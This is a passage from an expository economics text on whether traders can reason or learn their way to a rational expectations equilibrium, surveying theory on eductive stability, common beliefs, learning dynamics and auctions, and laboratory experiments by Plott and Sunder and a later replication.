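What a trader can infer from a price depends on the slopes of the other traders' demand schedules. If the others cut back sharply as the price rises, it takes very good news to push the price up, so she should treat a high price as a better sign and cut back less herself. The other traders face the same problem, so each has to guess what the rest will do.

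If each signal has a precision of 0.5, a trader's best slope is 1.75 minus 0.5 times the average slope. In equilibrium, all the slopes are 1.17. If it is common knowledge that the average slope is within 0.8 of 1.17, traders can infer that it is within 0.4, then 0.2, as in the crop market with a ratio of 0.5. If each signal has a precision of 1.5, the best slope is 4.75 minus 1.5 times the average. A mistake about the average now leads to a mistake 1.5 times as large in the opposite direction, so traders can't narrow the range of possible slopes by reasoning this way.

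The factor of 0.5 or 1.5 is the precision a trader gains from the price divided by the precision of her own signal. With signals of precision 0.5, the price adds 0.25, and with signals of precision 1.5, it adds 2.25. This illustrates Gabriel Desgranges's result that, if schedules are linear and traders start from a known band around the equilibrium, the equilibrium is eductively stable exactly when each trader learns less from the price than from her own signal.

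A mistake about other people's schedules costs a trader little and barely changes her order when the price adds little to what she already knows, but even a small mistake changes her order a lot when she relies mainly on the price. If everyone relies on the price, its link to the payoff depends on what traders guess about each other's guesses, and they can no longer work out what the price means.

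Desgranges, Geoffard and Guesnerie (2003), in *Do Prices Transmit Rationally Expected Information?*, find a similar problem in a market where some traders know whether an asset is good or bad and the others know only the price, which also reflects random supply. In the market's unique equilibrium, the price reveals part of the information. Traders can reason their way to this equilibrium only if the product of two effects, called sensitivity and amplification, is small. The product is small if total demand still falls steeply enough as the price rises, so that the search for information does not distort demand too much. The paper also finds that adding informed traders or noise can make the equilibrium either easier or harder to reach by reasoning.

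These results are a problem for Radner's equilibrium, because the prices it predicts usually reveal all of the traders' information. In the example with signals of precision 0.5, reducing the variance of supply from 1 to 0.25 makes the price more informative but raises the factor from 0.5 to 2. In a market like this, traders can reach the equilibrium by reasoning only if prices are fairly uninformative.

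### What common knowledge implies

Morris asks what follows if rationality and market clearing are common knowledge. He expands the list of states so that each one also specifies the price and what everyone buys. He then considers all the states in which it is common knowledge that markets clear and that everyone chooses rationally within their budget and knows the price and their own holdings and purchases. He proves that prices and purchases across those states form a rational expectations equilibrium.

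A large but finite number of levels of knowledge may not be enough. In one of Morris's examples, two traders exchange two goods in one of many equally likely, numbered states. Both prefer the second good in odd-numbered states and the first in even-numbered states, except that in the last state one of them likes both equally. The first trader cannot tell state 2 from 3, or 4 from 5, and the second cannot tell 1 from 2, or 3 from 4, and so on. If the goods always trade one for one, each trader usually has no reason to favour either good, and the market clears. It fails to clear only in state 1, because the first trader can identify that state and wants more of the second good.

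In the last of a thousand states, both traders know that the market clears, each knows that the other knows, and so on for hundreds of levels. But this is not common knowledge, and trading one for one in every state is not a rational expectations equilibrium. The market does have an equilibrium in which the first good is worth half as much as the second in odd-numbered states and twice as much in even-numbered states, except the last. Each trader could then use the price to tell neighbouring states apart.

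Morris's theorem does not provide the justification that Radner's equilibrium needs, because it assumes that traders have a common prior over the expanded list of states. They therefore already agree on how likely each price is after each joint signal. This agreement is much of what it means to share a forecast function, and it does not follow from rationality or market clearing.

Even with this agreement, prices may depend on something other than the traders' signals. Take the two-asset market in which the informed trader's weight on the first asset is 0.5 in both states and the uninformed trader's weights are 0.7 and 0.3. Suppose, as in another of Morris's examples, that an auctioneer sometimes picks the price at random. In state 2 the price is always 0.44. In state 1 it is 0.44 a quarter of the time and 0.6 otherwise. An uninformed trader who sees 0.44 thinks there is a one in five chance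 of state 1, so her average weight is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.38. The market then clears at (0.5 + 0.38)/2 = 0.44, the price she saw. If she sees 0.6, she knows it is state 1, and the market clears at that price too.

Everyone here is rational and has correct beliefs, but state 1 can have two prices, and a forecast function assigns only one price to each state. The outcome is therefore a rational expectations equilibrium only if we treat the auctioneer's random choice as part of the state. The price can depend on that choice even though no trader has seen it, because the traders' orders in state 1 clear the market at both prices and so don't determine which one occurs.

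### Agreement without a single price

That market is unusual because the informed trader's demand does not depend on what she knows. Dutta and Morris show that random prices are also possible in a wide class of more ordinary markets. In their "common beliefs equilibrium", traders have self-fulfilling beliefs and agree on how prices relate to signals. Unlike Radner's traders, these traders may think several prices are possible for the same joint signal.

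For example, suppose two traders in a two-asset market each get a high or low signal, and all four combinations are equally likely. Each trader's weight on the first asset depends more on the other's signal than on her own.

| Own signal | Other trader's signal | Weight on the first asset |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | 0.7 |
| Low | High | 0.6 |
| High | Low | 0.4 |
| Low | Low | 0.3 |

In the only rational expectations equilibrium, the price is 0.7 if both signals are high, 0.3 if both are low and 0.5 if they differ. Each trader can work out the other's signal from the price and her own.

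Now suppose that when the signals are the same, the price is 0.5 half the time. A trader with a high signal who sees 0.5 thinks there is a one in three chance that the other signal is also high, so her average weight is 0.7/3 + 2 × 0.4/3 = 0.5. A trader with a low signal who sees 0.5 has an average weight of 0.3/3 + 2 × 0.6/3, which is also 0.5. So the market clears at 0.5 whatever the signals are. Both traders know exactly how prices are related to signals, but neither can tell from a price of 0.5 what the other's signal is.

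Dutta and Morris prove that markets of this kind can have infinitely many common beliefs equilibria whose prices reveal only part of the traders' information, even when the only rational expectations equilibrium reveals all of it. They caution that their result shows only that such beliefs can come true. Still, traders who know the model and agree with one another cannot rule out these outcomes by logic.

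### Prices that traders cannot rule out

If traders do not have to agree on how prices relate to signals, many more prices are possible. In *Rationalizable Expectations*, Ben-Porath and Heifetz look for all price functions consistent with common knowledge of rationality and market clearing. Their traders do not know the true function and may disagree about it. Each function in the set must clear the market for some beliefs that assign positive probability only to functions in the set.

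Ben-Porath (2007), in *Trade with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, gives an example. There are two possible states, and each trader has a dollar to bet on which one has occurred. A ticket pays a dollar if it names the right state. Suppose that 30 percent of traders know the state and the rest know nothing and may believe anything. As in a betting pool, the price of each ticket equals the share of the money bet on it.

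Suppose the state is 1 and a ticket on it costs 0.8. If the state were 2, the informed traders would all bet on 2, and a ticket on state 1 could cost at most 0.7. The uninformed traders can therefore work out that the state is 1. But then everyone bets on state 1 and the price of its ticket must be 1, so a price of 0.8 is not consistent with common knowledge of rationality.

A price of 0.6, however, is consistent with common knowledge of rationality. In state 1, the price is 0.6 if the informed 30 percent of traders and another 30 percent, who are uninformed, bet on state 1. In state 2, the informed traders bet on state 2, but the price is still 0.6 if 60 percent of traders, all uninformed, bet on state 1. An uninformed trader who sees 0.6 cannot tell these cases apart, because she does not know what the other uninformed traders believe. She can reasonably bet on either state, and it can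 be common knowledge that this is true of every uninformed trader.

But 0.6 is not a rational expectations equilibrium price. As in the two-asset market, if two states had the same price, only the informed traders' orders would differ between them, so the market could not clear in both. The price therefore has to reveal the state, so the correct ticket costs a dollar.

When 30 percent of traders are informed, any price from 0.3 to 0.7 is consistent with common knowledge of rationality in either state, as is the equilibrium price. The range narrows to 0.45 to 0.55 when 45 percent are informed, and only the equilibrium price remains when more than half are. Ben-Porath shows that these ranges are the same whether traders like or dislike risk. Informed traders help here, unlike in the crop market, because they know what a ticket will pay and do not have to guess what others expect. Uninformed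 traders may bet against one another even though they cannot all gain. The no-trade theorems rule out such bets when people have a common prior.

In the land market, exactly half of the traders are informed. Whatever an outsider believes, she values a hectare at between 40 and 80. The price must therefore be between 40 and 60 after a good survey and between 20 and 40 after a bad one. So any price above 40 reveals a good survey, and once outsiders realise this, only 60 clears the market. Likewise, any price below 40 reveals a bad survey, and then only 20 clears the market. Traders with common knowledge of the model could therefore deduce Radner's prices in two steps, except that they could not rule out a price of exactly 40. If outsiders outnumbered companies, there would be a range of prices that traders could not rule out.

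Ben-Porath's approach also predicts whose information is certain to spread. Another example has three states. One group of traders can tell only whether the state is 1, and the other can tell only whether it is 3. If the first group has more than half the money, the second group always learns the exact state from the price, but the first group may be unable to tell state 2 from state 3.

### News and archives

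An uninformed trader in the betting market could interpret a price of 0.6 if she had a record of what happened at that price before. *News and Archival Information in Games* (Spiegler 2018) distinguishes news-information about the present case, such as the result of today's survey, from archive-information about how variables were related in past cases, such as how often land at a given price turned out to have ore. Rationalizability does not take archive-information into account, while Nash equilibrium assumes that every player has a complete archive.

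Radner's equilibrium allows people to have very little current information but assumes that they have good records of the past. The outsider in the land market knows nothing about the survey. If she has one record of past prices and another of where people found ore, but nothing that links the two, she cannot learn from the price. Spiegler assumes that people do not believe in correlations for which they have no direct evidence, so she would value land at 60 whatever its price. The market would then produce the naive prices of 50 and 30.

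To choose correctly, a trader needs to know only how her own signal, the price and the asset's value have been related in the past, which is even less than knowing Radner's forecast function.

Accurate but incomplete records can mislead people. In one of Spiegler's examples, two firms consider entering a market that has demand half the time. A firm can enter only if it has the right technology. Suppose that, when there is demand, a firm that enters earns 0.24 if it is alone and loses 0.76 if its rival enters too. Each firm is equally likely to have full or patchy records. When there is demand, a firm has the technology 50 percent of the time if its records are full and 70 percent of the time if they are patchy.

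In one equilibrium, firms with full records stay out, and firms with patchy records enter 80 percent of the time when they have the technology. A given rival therefore enters in ½ × 0.7 × 0.8 = 28 percent of cases with demand, so an entrant loses 0.04 on average when there is demand. Entrants can learn only two things from their patchy records: firms have the technology in 60 percent of cases with demand, and firms with the technology enter 40 percent of the time. They multiply these to get 24 percent, so they expect to break even. Their estimate is too low because the firms most likely to have the technology when there is demand are also the most likely to use it.

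### Equilibrium as a result of experience

Defenders of Radner's equilibrium can reply that it describes what people do after long experience, so nobody has to derive it. Spiegler interprets equilibrium as a steady state in which people learn from a long record of similar cases. An outsider who has seen a hundred sales at 60 and knows that half of those tracts had ore can value the land correctly without thinking about anyone else's reasoning.

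This is a good answer to the claim that the equilibrium requires common knowledge. Experience can also rule out some outcomes that reasoning cannot. If the betting market had often produced a price of 0.6, a record of the results would show how often each state had occurred at that price. Uninformed traders who used the record would agree on the odds, and the disagreement that supported the price would disappear. But experience would not rule out the random prices in Dutta and Morris's markets, because traders' beliefs there already match a complete record.

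In some economies, people can reach the equilibrium through experience but not through reasoning alone. In *Eductive Stability in Real Business Cycle Models*, Evans, Guesnerie and McGough (2014) study households that plan their saving over an infinite future. Suppose the economy starts in equilibrium, but everyone expects its stock of capital to stay 1 percent above the equilibrium level. They then expect lower returns and plan to save less, so capital falls steadily. If it falls by 0.1 percent of the equilibrium level each year, after twenty years it is 2 percent below equilibrium, twice as far away as people expected. Evans and colleagues prove that reasoning alone never leads people to the equilibrium, however close to it their expectations start. If households instead update their forecasts from what they observe, the economy converges for a wide range of parameter values.

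The appeal to experience works only if people have relevant records. When an asset trades for the first time, no such records exist. Records can also come from a time when people behaved differently, as when outsiders have seen only the naive land prices. We also can't assume that people would learn from experience an equilibrium they could reach by reasoning, since Desgranges and colleagues find that learning in real time has "strikingly different features."

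## Whether trading procedures and repeated experience lead to the equilibrium

If traders cannot reason their way to the equilibrium, the rules of the market or long experience might still lead them to it. Any account of how this happens has to deal with a circularity in Radner's definition, in which each trader decides how much to buy after seeing the price, but the price depends on what everyone decides to buy. *Strategic market games with interim price information* calls this the "chicken-egg" problem of rational expectations.

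### Orders that cover every price

One answer is to let traders submit demand schedules, which list how many units they want at each possible price. Traders submit these before seeing the price, but they can choose the quantity at each price based on what they would infer from it.

In the land market, a company asks for 80 − p hectares at price p after a good survey, and 40 − p after a bad one. Suppose the outsiders think that land is always worth 20 more than its price. Each of them then asks for 20 hectares at every price. After a good survey, the market clears when (80 − p) + 20 = 40, so the price is 60. After a bad survey, the price is 20. The outsiders are right, because land is worth 80 after a good survey and 40 after a bad one.

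These are the prices in Radner's equilibrium, and the schedules are also a Bayes Nash equilibrium. No single outsider can affect the price, and none would want a different amount after seeing it. The companies' schedules depend on the survey, so the price reflects it.

But the outsiders wrote the right schedule only because they already knew how prices relate to the value of land. Demand schedules let traders use the forecast function but don't explain how traders came to have it. They also can't produce an equilibrium in a market that has none. In the two-asset market with uninformed weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the uninformed trader will want to change any schedule she submits once she works out what the resulting prices mean.

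### Trading first and learning afterwards

Dubey, Geanakoplos and Shubik (1982), in *Revelation of Information in Strategic Market Games*, object that Radner's model "does not even begin to describe" how information gets into prices. They don't think demand schedules solve the problem, because Beja showed that a game with such schedules can have Nash equilibria that are not rational expectations equilibria, and because they doubt that real people could do the computation. They point out that a farmer brings his wheat to market whatever the price is going to be, and often learns only from that price that he should have planted something else.

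In their own model, traders act on their private information, see the resulting prices, and then trade again. Everyone puts all their goods up for sale and divides their money among the goods they want to buy. The price of a good is the money people spend on it divided by the amount on sale.

Suppose the first round of trading in the two-asset market with uninformed weights of 0.7 and 0.3 produces the naive price of 0.55 or 0.45, depending on the state. If all the traders then receive new holdings and trade again in the same state, the uninformed ones know the state from the first-round price. The price is now 0.65 or 0.35, so the market reaches Radner's prices one round late.

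Private information is valuable in the first round. If one uninformed trader had learned the state in advance, she could have divided her money better, and the gain would have been worth as much to her as 9 percent more of both assets. In the second round, the information is worth nothing because everybody has it. Grossman's paradox does not arise, because people who pay for information can use it before the price reveals it. However, Dubey and colleagues find that their game may have no equilibrium if traders can buy and sell the information.

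Dubey and colleagues give an example in which people trade in both rounds because the prices differ, even though the goods in the two rounds are perfect substitutes and traders will know more in the second.

When there are so many traders that none affects the price, equilibria generically exist in this model and first-round prices reveal the state. *Revelation of Information in a Nash Equilibrium* (Dubey, 1982) extends the result about revelation to a broad class of games in which players observe a summary of earlier moves. With only a few traders, revelation can fail, and small changes in tastes or holdings do not restore it. Traders may withhold their information in the first round because of how the others would respond in the second.

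The uninformed trader in this model learns the state from the price, but she must already know which state each price indicates. For example, to infer state 1 from a price of 0.55, she has to know that informed traders spend 60 percent of their money on the first asset in that state and that uninformed traders spend 50 percent.

### Traders who know that they move the price

A large trader who submits a demand schedule should also consider her own effect on the price. Suppose an asset would trade at 10 without her, and each unit she buys raises the price by 0.1. She is risk-neutral and knows the asset is worth 12. If she took the price as given, she would keep buying until the price reached 12 and make no profit. If she accounts for her effect, she buys ten units at a price of 11 and makes a profit of 10.

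Suppose other people buy four units for reasons unrelated to the asset's value, so that the price is 10.4 before the trader buys anything. If she took the price as given, she would still push it to 12, and anyone could read the value from the price. If she allows for her effect on the price, she buys eight units and the price is 11.2. But the price would also be 11.2 if nobody else had bought anything and the asset were worth 12.4, so an onlooker cannot tell from the price what she knows.

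Kyle (1989), in *Informed Speculation with Imperfect Competition*, works out the Nash equilibrium when all informed traders behave like this. Prices reveal less than they would if traders took them as given. Kyle finds that prices don't become fully informative as noise trading disappears or as traders become risk-neutral, although they do in the competitive model. With less noise, each order is more likely to reflect information, so it moves the price further and informed traders trade less. Their information therefore keeps some value, which gives them a reason to pay for it.

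### A large double auction

Kyle's market would break down without noise traders. In *Toward a Strategic Foundation for Rational Expectations Equilibrium*, Reny and Perry (2006) instead used a double auction in which every trader has information and uses it strategically. Each buyer names the most he would pay for one unit, and each seller names the least she would accept. The auctioneer then sets a single market-clearing price for all trades.

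The main example has very many traders, half of whom own a unit of the good. The good's quality, ω, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Each trader's signal, x, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to ω, and the good is worth x + ω to that trader. If everyone knew ω, the half with the higher signals would end up with the good. The price would be 3ω/2, which is the good's value to a trader with the middle signal, ω/2. This is also the price in the revealing rational expectations equilibrium.

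In the auction, nobody knows ω, but there is an equilibrium in which everyone bids three times their signal. The middle bid sets the price, so the price is again 3ω/2. To see why a trader with signal x should bid 3x, suppose the price is 3x. Her signal is then the middle one, so ω is 2x and the good is worth x + 2x = 3x to her. If the price is lower, ω is lower too, but the good's value to her falls by less than the price does, so she gains from having a unit. If the price is higher, it exceeds the good's value to her, so she is better off without a unit.

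For example, a trader with a signal of 0.4 would estimate the good's value at about 1.05 if she used only her signal. But she bids 1.2, because a price that high would raise her estimate of the quality. If ω is 0.6, the price is 0.9, and she gets a unit worth 1.0 to her.

In an auction with a finite number of traders, buyers have a reason to bid slightly low and sellers to ask slightly high. Reny and Perry prove that these incentives have little effect in a large market. If there are enough traders and bids must come from a fine enough grid of prices, there is generically an equilibrium in which everyone bids almost as they would in a market with infinitely many traders. With high probability, the price is very close to the revealing price, and almost every unit goes to someone who should have it.

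The proof depends on several assumptions:

- Traders are risk-neutral, want at most one unit each, and differ in advance only in whether they own one.
- Given the quality, their signals are independent draws from the same distribution, and a higher signal is good news about the quality.
- A trader's own signal affects what the good is worth to her, at least slightly, even when she knows its quality.

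Because bids must lie on a grid, many people may make the same bid, and some of them will then miss out. A buyer may therefore bid more than she wants to pay, to be sure of getting a unit if the price is one step lower. A better signal would make her think the higher price more likely, so she might bid less. Reny and Perry rule this out when the grid is fine and the market is large enough for that grid. They do not show that small markets have such an equilibrium.

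The auction also always has an equilibrium with no trade, in which buyers bid zero and sellers ask for more than anyone would pay. So the auction's rules allow traders to reach Radner's outcome but do not guarantee it.

Barelli, Govindan and Wilson (2024) find in *Strategic Foundations of Efficient Rational Expectations* that when traders are of several types, auctions and similar procedures give the rational expectations outcome if and only if the efficient allocation has a monotonicity property, which limits how much the types can differ. The two-asset market suggests why this limit is needed. In equilibrium, the uninformed trader buys the first asset when its price is 0.65 and sells it when its price is 0.35. The trader cannot do this with an ordinary bid, because a bid that wins at a high price also wins at a low one.

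Reny and Perry's auction explains how information gets into the price, which Radner's definition leaves out. But a trader who bids three times her signal must know that the others do the same, and how their signals depend on the quality. She could calculate the forecast function from those two facts. The auction therefore needs the same agreement in beliefs that common knowledge of rationality often fails to produce.

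### Announcing back and forth

People may be able to infer what others know if they can revise their choices several times while the state stays the same, as workers and firms do when they keep rematching. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) studies the simplest case, in which two people take turns announcing how likely they think an event is.

Suppose there are nine equally likely states and the event is {3,4}. Ann's information partition is {1,2,3}, {4,5,6}, {7,8,9}, and Bob's is {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8}, {9}. The true state is 1. Ann knows only that the state is 1, 2 or 3, so she says the event has probability 1/3. Bob knows only that it is 1, 2, 3 or 4, so he says 1/2.

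| Speaker | Probability | States this rules out | What the speaker would have said in those states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1/3 | 7, 8, 9 | 0 |
| Bob | 1/2 | 5, 6 | 0 |
| Ann | 1/3 | 4 | 1 |
| Bob | 1/3 | None | – |

Ann's second announcement is the same as her first, but Bob learns from it. If the state had been 4, she would have known only that it was 4, 5 or 6. Bob's announcement would then have ruled out 5 and 6, and she would have said 1. Because she still says 1/3, Bob can rule out 4. He changes his answer to 1/3, and further announcements would change nothing.

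Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis prove that two people with a common prior and finite partitions always reach agreement in this way, though it can take a long time. They also show that, for any number of steps, there is an example in which both people repeat the same conflicting probabilities until the last step, when they suddenly agree. An observer who saw only the repetition might wrongly conclude that the two people had stopped learning.

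Ann and Bob end up with the same probability as if they had told each other everything, since together they know the state is 1, 2 or 3. This does not always happen. In the earlier example with two fair coins, both would put the chance of a match at 1/2 and agree immediately, without pooling what they saw.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that such cases are rare, much as Radner showed that prices are usually revealing. Suppose Bob's coin lands heads 51 percent of the time. Ann says 0.51 if her coin shows heads and 0.49 if it shows tails, so Bob can tell what she saw. In general, the first announcement reveals everything the speaker knows unless the probabilities are specially chosen. But this requires precise announcements, just as Radner's result requires traders to read prices precisely. If Ann rounds to the nearest tenth, she says 0.5 in both cases.

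Each person must also know the other's partition and be sure that the other is drawing the right conclusions. Suppose the state is 4 and Ann doesn't think about what Bob's announcement means. She says 1/3 again when she should say 1. Bob then wrongly rules out state 4, and they agree on 1/3 for an event that has happened. So people can learn what others have seen through this process only if they can already interpret one another's announcements correctly.

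It also requires honesty. Ann and Bob gain nothing by misleading each other, but a firm that knows there is oil under the next tract would not announce the odds before the auction.

### Learning a relationship that learning changes

If traders face the same kind of situation many times, they can learn the forecast function from records of prices and values. But when they use what they learn, they change the function.

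Suppose the outsiders in the land market believe that a hectare is worth a + bp on average when its price is p. At first they ignore the price, so a is 60, b is 0, and the prices are 50 and 30. Land is worth 80 and 40 on average at those prices, and the line through these points is 2p − 20. But if all the outsiders adopted this line as their belief, each would want p − 20 hectares. After a good survey, total demand would be (80 − p) + (p − 20) = 60 hectares at any price. Only 40 are on sale, so the market could not clear.

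Now suppose the outsiders are more cautious, and after each round of sales they move a tenth of the way from their old line to the one in their latest records. In the second round they believe land is worth 52 + 0.2p, and the prices are 51.1 and 28.9. These prices change the line in their records, bringing it closer to the one they believe. After ten revisions, the prices are 58.1 and 21.9, and they continue towards Radner's prices of 60 and 20.

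The market-clearing prices are 40/(2 − b) apart and the values are always 40 apart, so the slope in the records is 2 − b. If outsiders believe the slope is below 1, the slope in the records is above 1. Moving their belief part of the way toward the recorded slope therefore brings it closer to 1, where the two slopes are equal.

When people fit such a line to all their past data, economists call it least-squares learning. Each new round counts for less as the records grow, so beliefs change slowly. Norman (2012), in *Learning Within Rational-Expectations Equilibrium*, lists a 1982 paper by Margaret Bray among the works on whether people who estimate this way will learn rational expectations. In examples like the land market, slow learning leads to the equilibrium if raising the slope people believe in by 1 raises the slope in the records by less than 1. The land market meets this condition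 because the slope in the records falls by 1.

This condition can fail even when Radner's equilibrium exists and its prices are revealing. In the two-asset market, suppose the informed weights are 0.6 in state 1 and 0.4 in state 2, but the uninformed weights are 0.3 in state 1 and 0.7 in state 2. Radner's equilibrium price is 0.45 in state 1 and 0.55 in state 2. If the uninformed traders ignore the price, the market price is instead 0.55 in state 1 and 0.45 in state 2.

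In the traders' records, the first asset is less useful to them when its price is high. So they buy less of it in state 1, where its price is higher, and more in state 2, which brings the two prices closer together. The same difference in usefulness now goes with a smaller difference in price, so the line in their records becomes even steeper. If they believe the slope is b, the slope in their records is 2b − 4, so a change in the slope they believe in changes the recorded slope by twice as much.

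After ten revisions of a tenth each, the prices are 0.512 and 0.488. They keep approaching 0.5 but never cross it, as they would have to do to reach the equilibrium. The uninformed traders' weights approach 0.4 and 0.6, so the weights stay wrong however long the traders keep records.

Blume and Easley (1993), in *Rational Expectations and Rational Learning*, describe a similar result from their 1982 work, in which traders choose among several models of the economy but ignore how their beliefs affect prices. Those beliefs may settle on a wrong model or never settle.

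### What rational learners must already believe

A more sophisticated learner would take into account that everyone else is learning too. Bray and Kreps call this learning within an equilibrium, as opposed to learning about one. The learner starts with probabilities for all the ways the economy might develop and revises them by Bayes' rule. Blume and Easley call this rational learning.

Bayes' rule alone does not ensure that traders learn to predict. Suppose good and bad surveys alternate, but a trader starts by thinking that every sequence of results is equally likely. However many surveys she sees, she learns only about past results and still thinks the next survey has an even chance of being good.

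To learn what prices mean, a trader has to start by giving some probability to the true model of the whole process. In the land market, she would have to consider the path on which prices start at 50 and 30, then move to 51.1 and 28.9, and so on, not just the pattern that will hold once everyone has finished learning. That path depends on what the other outsiders believed at the start and how quickly they revise their beliefs, so each outsider needs beliefs about the others' beliefs.

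If the set of possibilities is large enough to include all this, Blume and Easley warn that Bayesian learning will typically not lead to correct predictions. If the economist assumes a small set that contains the truth, learning can succeed, but the assumption already builds in much of the agreement that learning was supposed to explain. Blume and Easley prove one such result for an economy with trade at a series of dates. People's forecasts become correct if, after seeing the first price, they give positive probability to the prices that actually follow. This condition is easy to meet when the first price reveals everything relevant, but they admit that "the assumption is almost the result."

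Learners must also give the right weight to new data and to their existing beliefs. In another of Blume and Easley's models, people bet on which of two events will happen, and each person considers two possible values for the odds, one of them correct. Their beliefs never settle if they give too much weight to new data, and may settle on the wrong odds if they give too much to what they already believe.

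Market prices can become accurate even if many traders do not learn, because traders with more accurate beliefs get richer. Suppose an event has a 50 percent chance each period, some traders know this, and others are certain that the chance is 60 percent. If they all have logarithmic utility and save the same share of their wealth, the traders with the wrong odds lose about 2 percent per period, on average, relative to the others. The accurate traders end up with almost all the wealth, and the price of an asset that pays a dollar if the event happens approaches 50 cents.

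Differences in saving can reverse this. If the accurate traders save 95 percent of their wealth each period and the others save 98 percent, the others eventually own almost everything and the price settles at 0.60. Blume and Easley point out that accuracy and saving may be related, since people who pay for better information may well be more or less patient than others. The model also leaves out the inference from prices that Radner's traders have to make, because nobody in it has private information.

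### Testing beliefs and replacing them

Norman proposes a form of learning in which each person acts on a hypothesis about how the economy works. From time to time, they collect data for a while and test the hypothesis, keeping it if it passes and picking a new one at random if it fails. They nearly always do what is best given their hypothesis, but there is a small chance that they will take any other action open to them. People don't need to start with any belief in the true model, or to know what others want.

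Norman proves that if people choose well enough, set their tests finely enough and collect enough data, they spend almost all their time close to a rational expectations equilibrium. Long tests rarely reject a right hypothesis or pass a clearly wrong one. For example, suppose a person rejects the right hypothesis in one test out of a thousand, almost always rejects a wrong one, and has a one in twenty chance of picking the right one each time they pick a new hypothesis. They will then hold the right hypothesis for about a thousand tests at a stretch and need about twenty to find it again, so they are right about 98 percent of the time.

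The occasional random choices matter because a false belief can otherwise persist by preventing the actions that would disprove it. Chain 2, for example, never opened a shop because it thought chain 1 picked sites at random, and opening one now and then would have exposed the mistake.

The result doesn't show how long people need to reach the equilibrium for the first time. The right hypothesis for each person depends on how everyone else behaves, so people may have to find compatible hypotheses. If ten people each had an independent one in twenty chance of finding the right hypothesis and all had to succeed at once, the odds would be about one in ten trillion. Each person's set of hypotheses must also include the correct one for any way the others might behave.

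Norman's theorem is about the economy as a whole, where people need to predict things like inflation and everyone sees the same data, so nobody has a private signal that others try to infer from the price. An outsider in the land market could test a forecast function in the same way, by comparing prices with what the land turned out to be worth, but the theorem does not cover that case.

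## What laboratory experiments show

Outside a laboratory, it is hard to check whether a price reflects what traders know, because researchers can't observe all of that information. In an experiment, researchers choose the signals traders receive and the asset's payoffs, so they can calculate Radner's equilibrium price and compare it with the price at which people trade.

If the two differ, the market may have no equilibrium, or traders may draw the wrong inferences from the price or fail to coordinate their expectations. All the laboratory markets below have an equilibrium, so any failure must come from inference or coordination.

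### Insiders and scattered clues

In 1982 Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder reported an experiment in which some traders knew the state and the others did not. Traders earned different amounts from the same asset. After a few rounds, the asset nearly always ended up with the traders who could earn the most from it, so the uninformed traders were acting as if they knew the state too. Banks points out in *Price-Conveyed Information vs. Observed Insider Behavior* that the insiders were the same people throughout, so the others may have learned the state by watching them instead of the price.

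Plott and Sunder (1983; journal version 1988) gave traders a harder task in *Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets*. The state was X, Y or Z, and no trader knew which. If it was X, the experimenters told a random half of the traders that it was not Y, and the other half that it was not Z. The traders, eight or twelve students, then traded by calling out bids and offers. At the end of the round the asset paid its dividend, and a new round began with a new state.

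Suppose the asset pays everyone 50 in state X, 240 in Y and 490 in Z, and the states are equally likely. Plott and Sunder compared Radner's equilibrium with two other models. In the first, traders use only their own clue. A trader who knows that the state is not Y values the asset at (50 + 490)/2 = 270. Traders have enough cash to buy every unit, so the highest valuation sets the price. In the second, traders pay no more than they are certain to get back.

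| State | Radner's equilibrium | Traders use only their own clue | Traders pay only what is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50 | 270 | 50 |
| Y | 240 | 365 | 240 |
| Z | 490 | 365 | 240 |

Traders who started at the prices in the third column could reason their way to the equilibrium. A price of 270 occurs only in state X. If the price is 365, the state is Y or Z, so anyone who knows the state is not Y can conclude that it is Z and bid up to 490. If nobody bids above 365, the others can conclude that the state is Y.

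In one market with these payoffs and slightly different odds, traders did reach the rational expectations equilibrium. Over the last five rounds, the average price was 240 in the first two, when the state was Y, 50 in the third, when it was X, and 489 in the last two, when it was Z.

### Why one kind of market failed

Radner's equilibrium predicted prices well when the asset paid everyone the same amount, as in the example. It also predicted prices well when traders earned different amounts but there were three securities, each of which paid only in its own state. It predicted prices badly when traders earned different amounts from a single security. In one such market, the equilibrium price ranged from 310 to 590 depending on the state, but after seventeen rounds the actual price was still about the same in every state.

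Plott and Sunder measured efficiency as the share of the possible gains from trade that traders achieved. It averaged 47 percent with a single security and differing payoffs, and about 90 percent with a security for each state.

They suspect the difference lies in what traders could infer about one another's motives. If each state has its own security, a trader who knows that the state is not X knows that the X security is worthless to everyone, so she offers to sell it. A trader who knows that the state is not Y can see this offer, conclude that the state is Z, and bid for the Z security. The bids and offers fit this explanation. In 12 of 18 rounds, the opening move was an offer to sell a worthless security by someone who knew it was worthless, which would happen by chance about a fifth of the time. In 15 of the 18, the first move in the market for the valuable security was a bid.

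It is harder to infer what a trader knows from a bid for a single security. In one of the markets that failed, half the traders earned 70 in state X, 160 in Y and 300 in Z, while the other half earned 230, 90 and 60. A bid of 170 could come from a trader in the first group who knew that the state was not X, or from one in the second group who knew that it was not Z. Traders did not know one another's payoffs, so they could not tell these bids apart.

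More time did not solve the problem, at least over seventeen rounds. Experience with earlier markets did not help either, although the markets with experienced traders also tended to have more kinds of trader, which may have made them harder. A single price could carry the information, since a single security worked when everyone earned the same from it. According to the review in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026), Forsythe and Lundholm found in 1990 that prices are more likely to combine traders' information when traders have repeated experience and the payoffs are common knowledge. This supports Plott and Sunder's explanation.

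Inference was the main cause of the failure, but coordination also played a part. When the price hardly changed with the state, traders could not learn from past rounds what it meant. Knowing Radner's forecast function would not have helped a trader read the price, because the other traders' trades did not make prices follow that function.

Analysts often test market efficiency by checking whether simple trading rules, such as buying after the price has risen by a certain amount, earn more than buying and holding. In these markets the rules did not earn more, even though prices were far from the equilibrium, so the test would not have detected the gap.

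### A replication with four times the data

Plott and Sunder ran only five markets of the two successful kinds. In all five, the final prices were closer to Radner's equilibrium than to either rival. If the equilibrium were no better than a given rival at predicting prices, it would come closer in all five markets by chance one time in 32.

Corgnet, Deck and colleagues (2020), in *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information*, repeated each of these five markets four times with 144 undergraduates. They registered their plan in advance and ran the auctions by hand, as in the original. The auctioneer did not know the equilibrium price.

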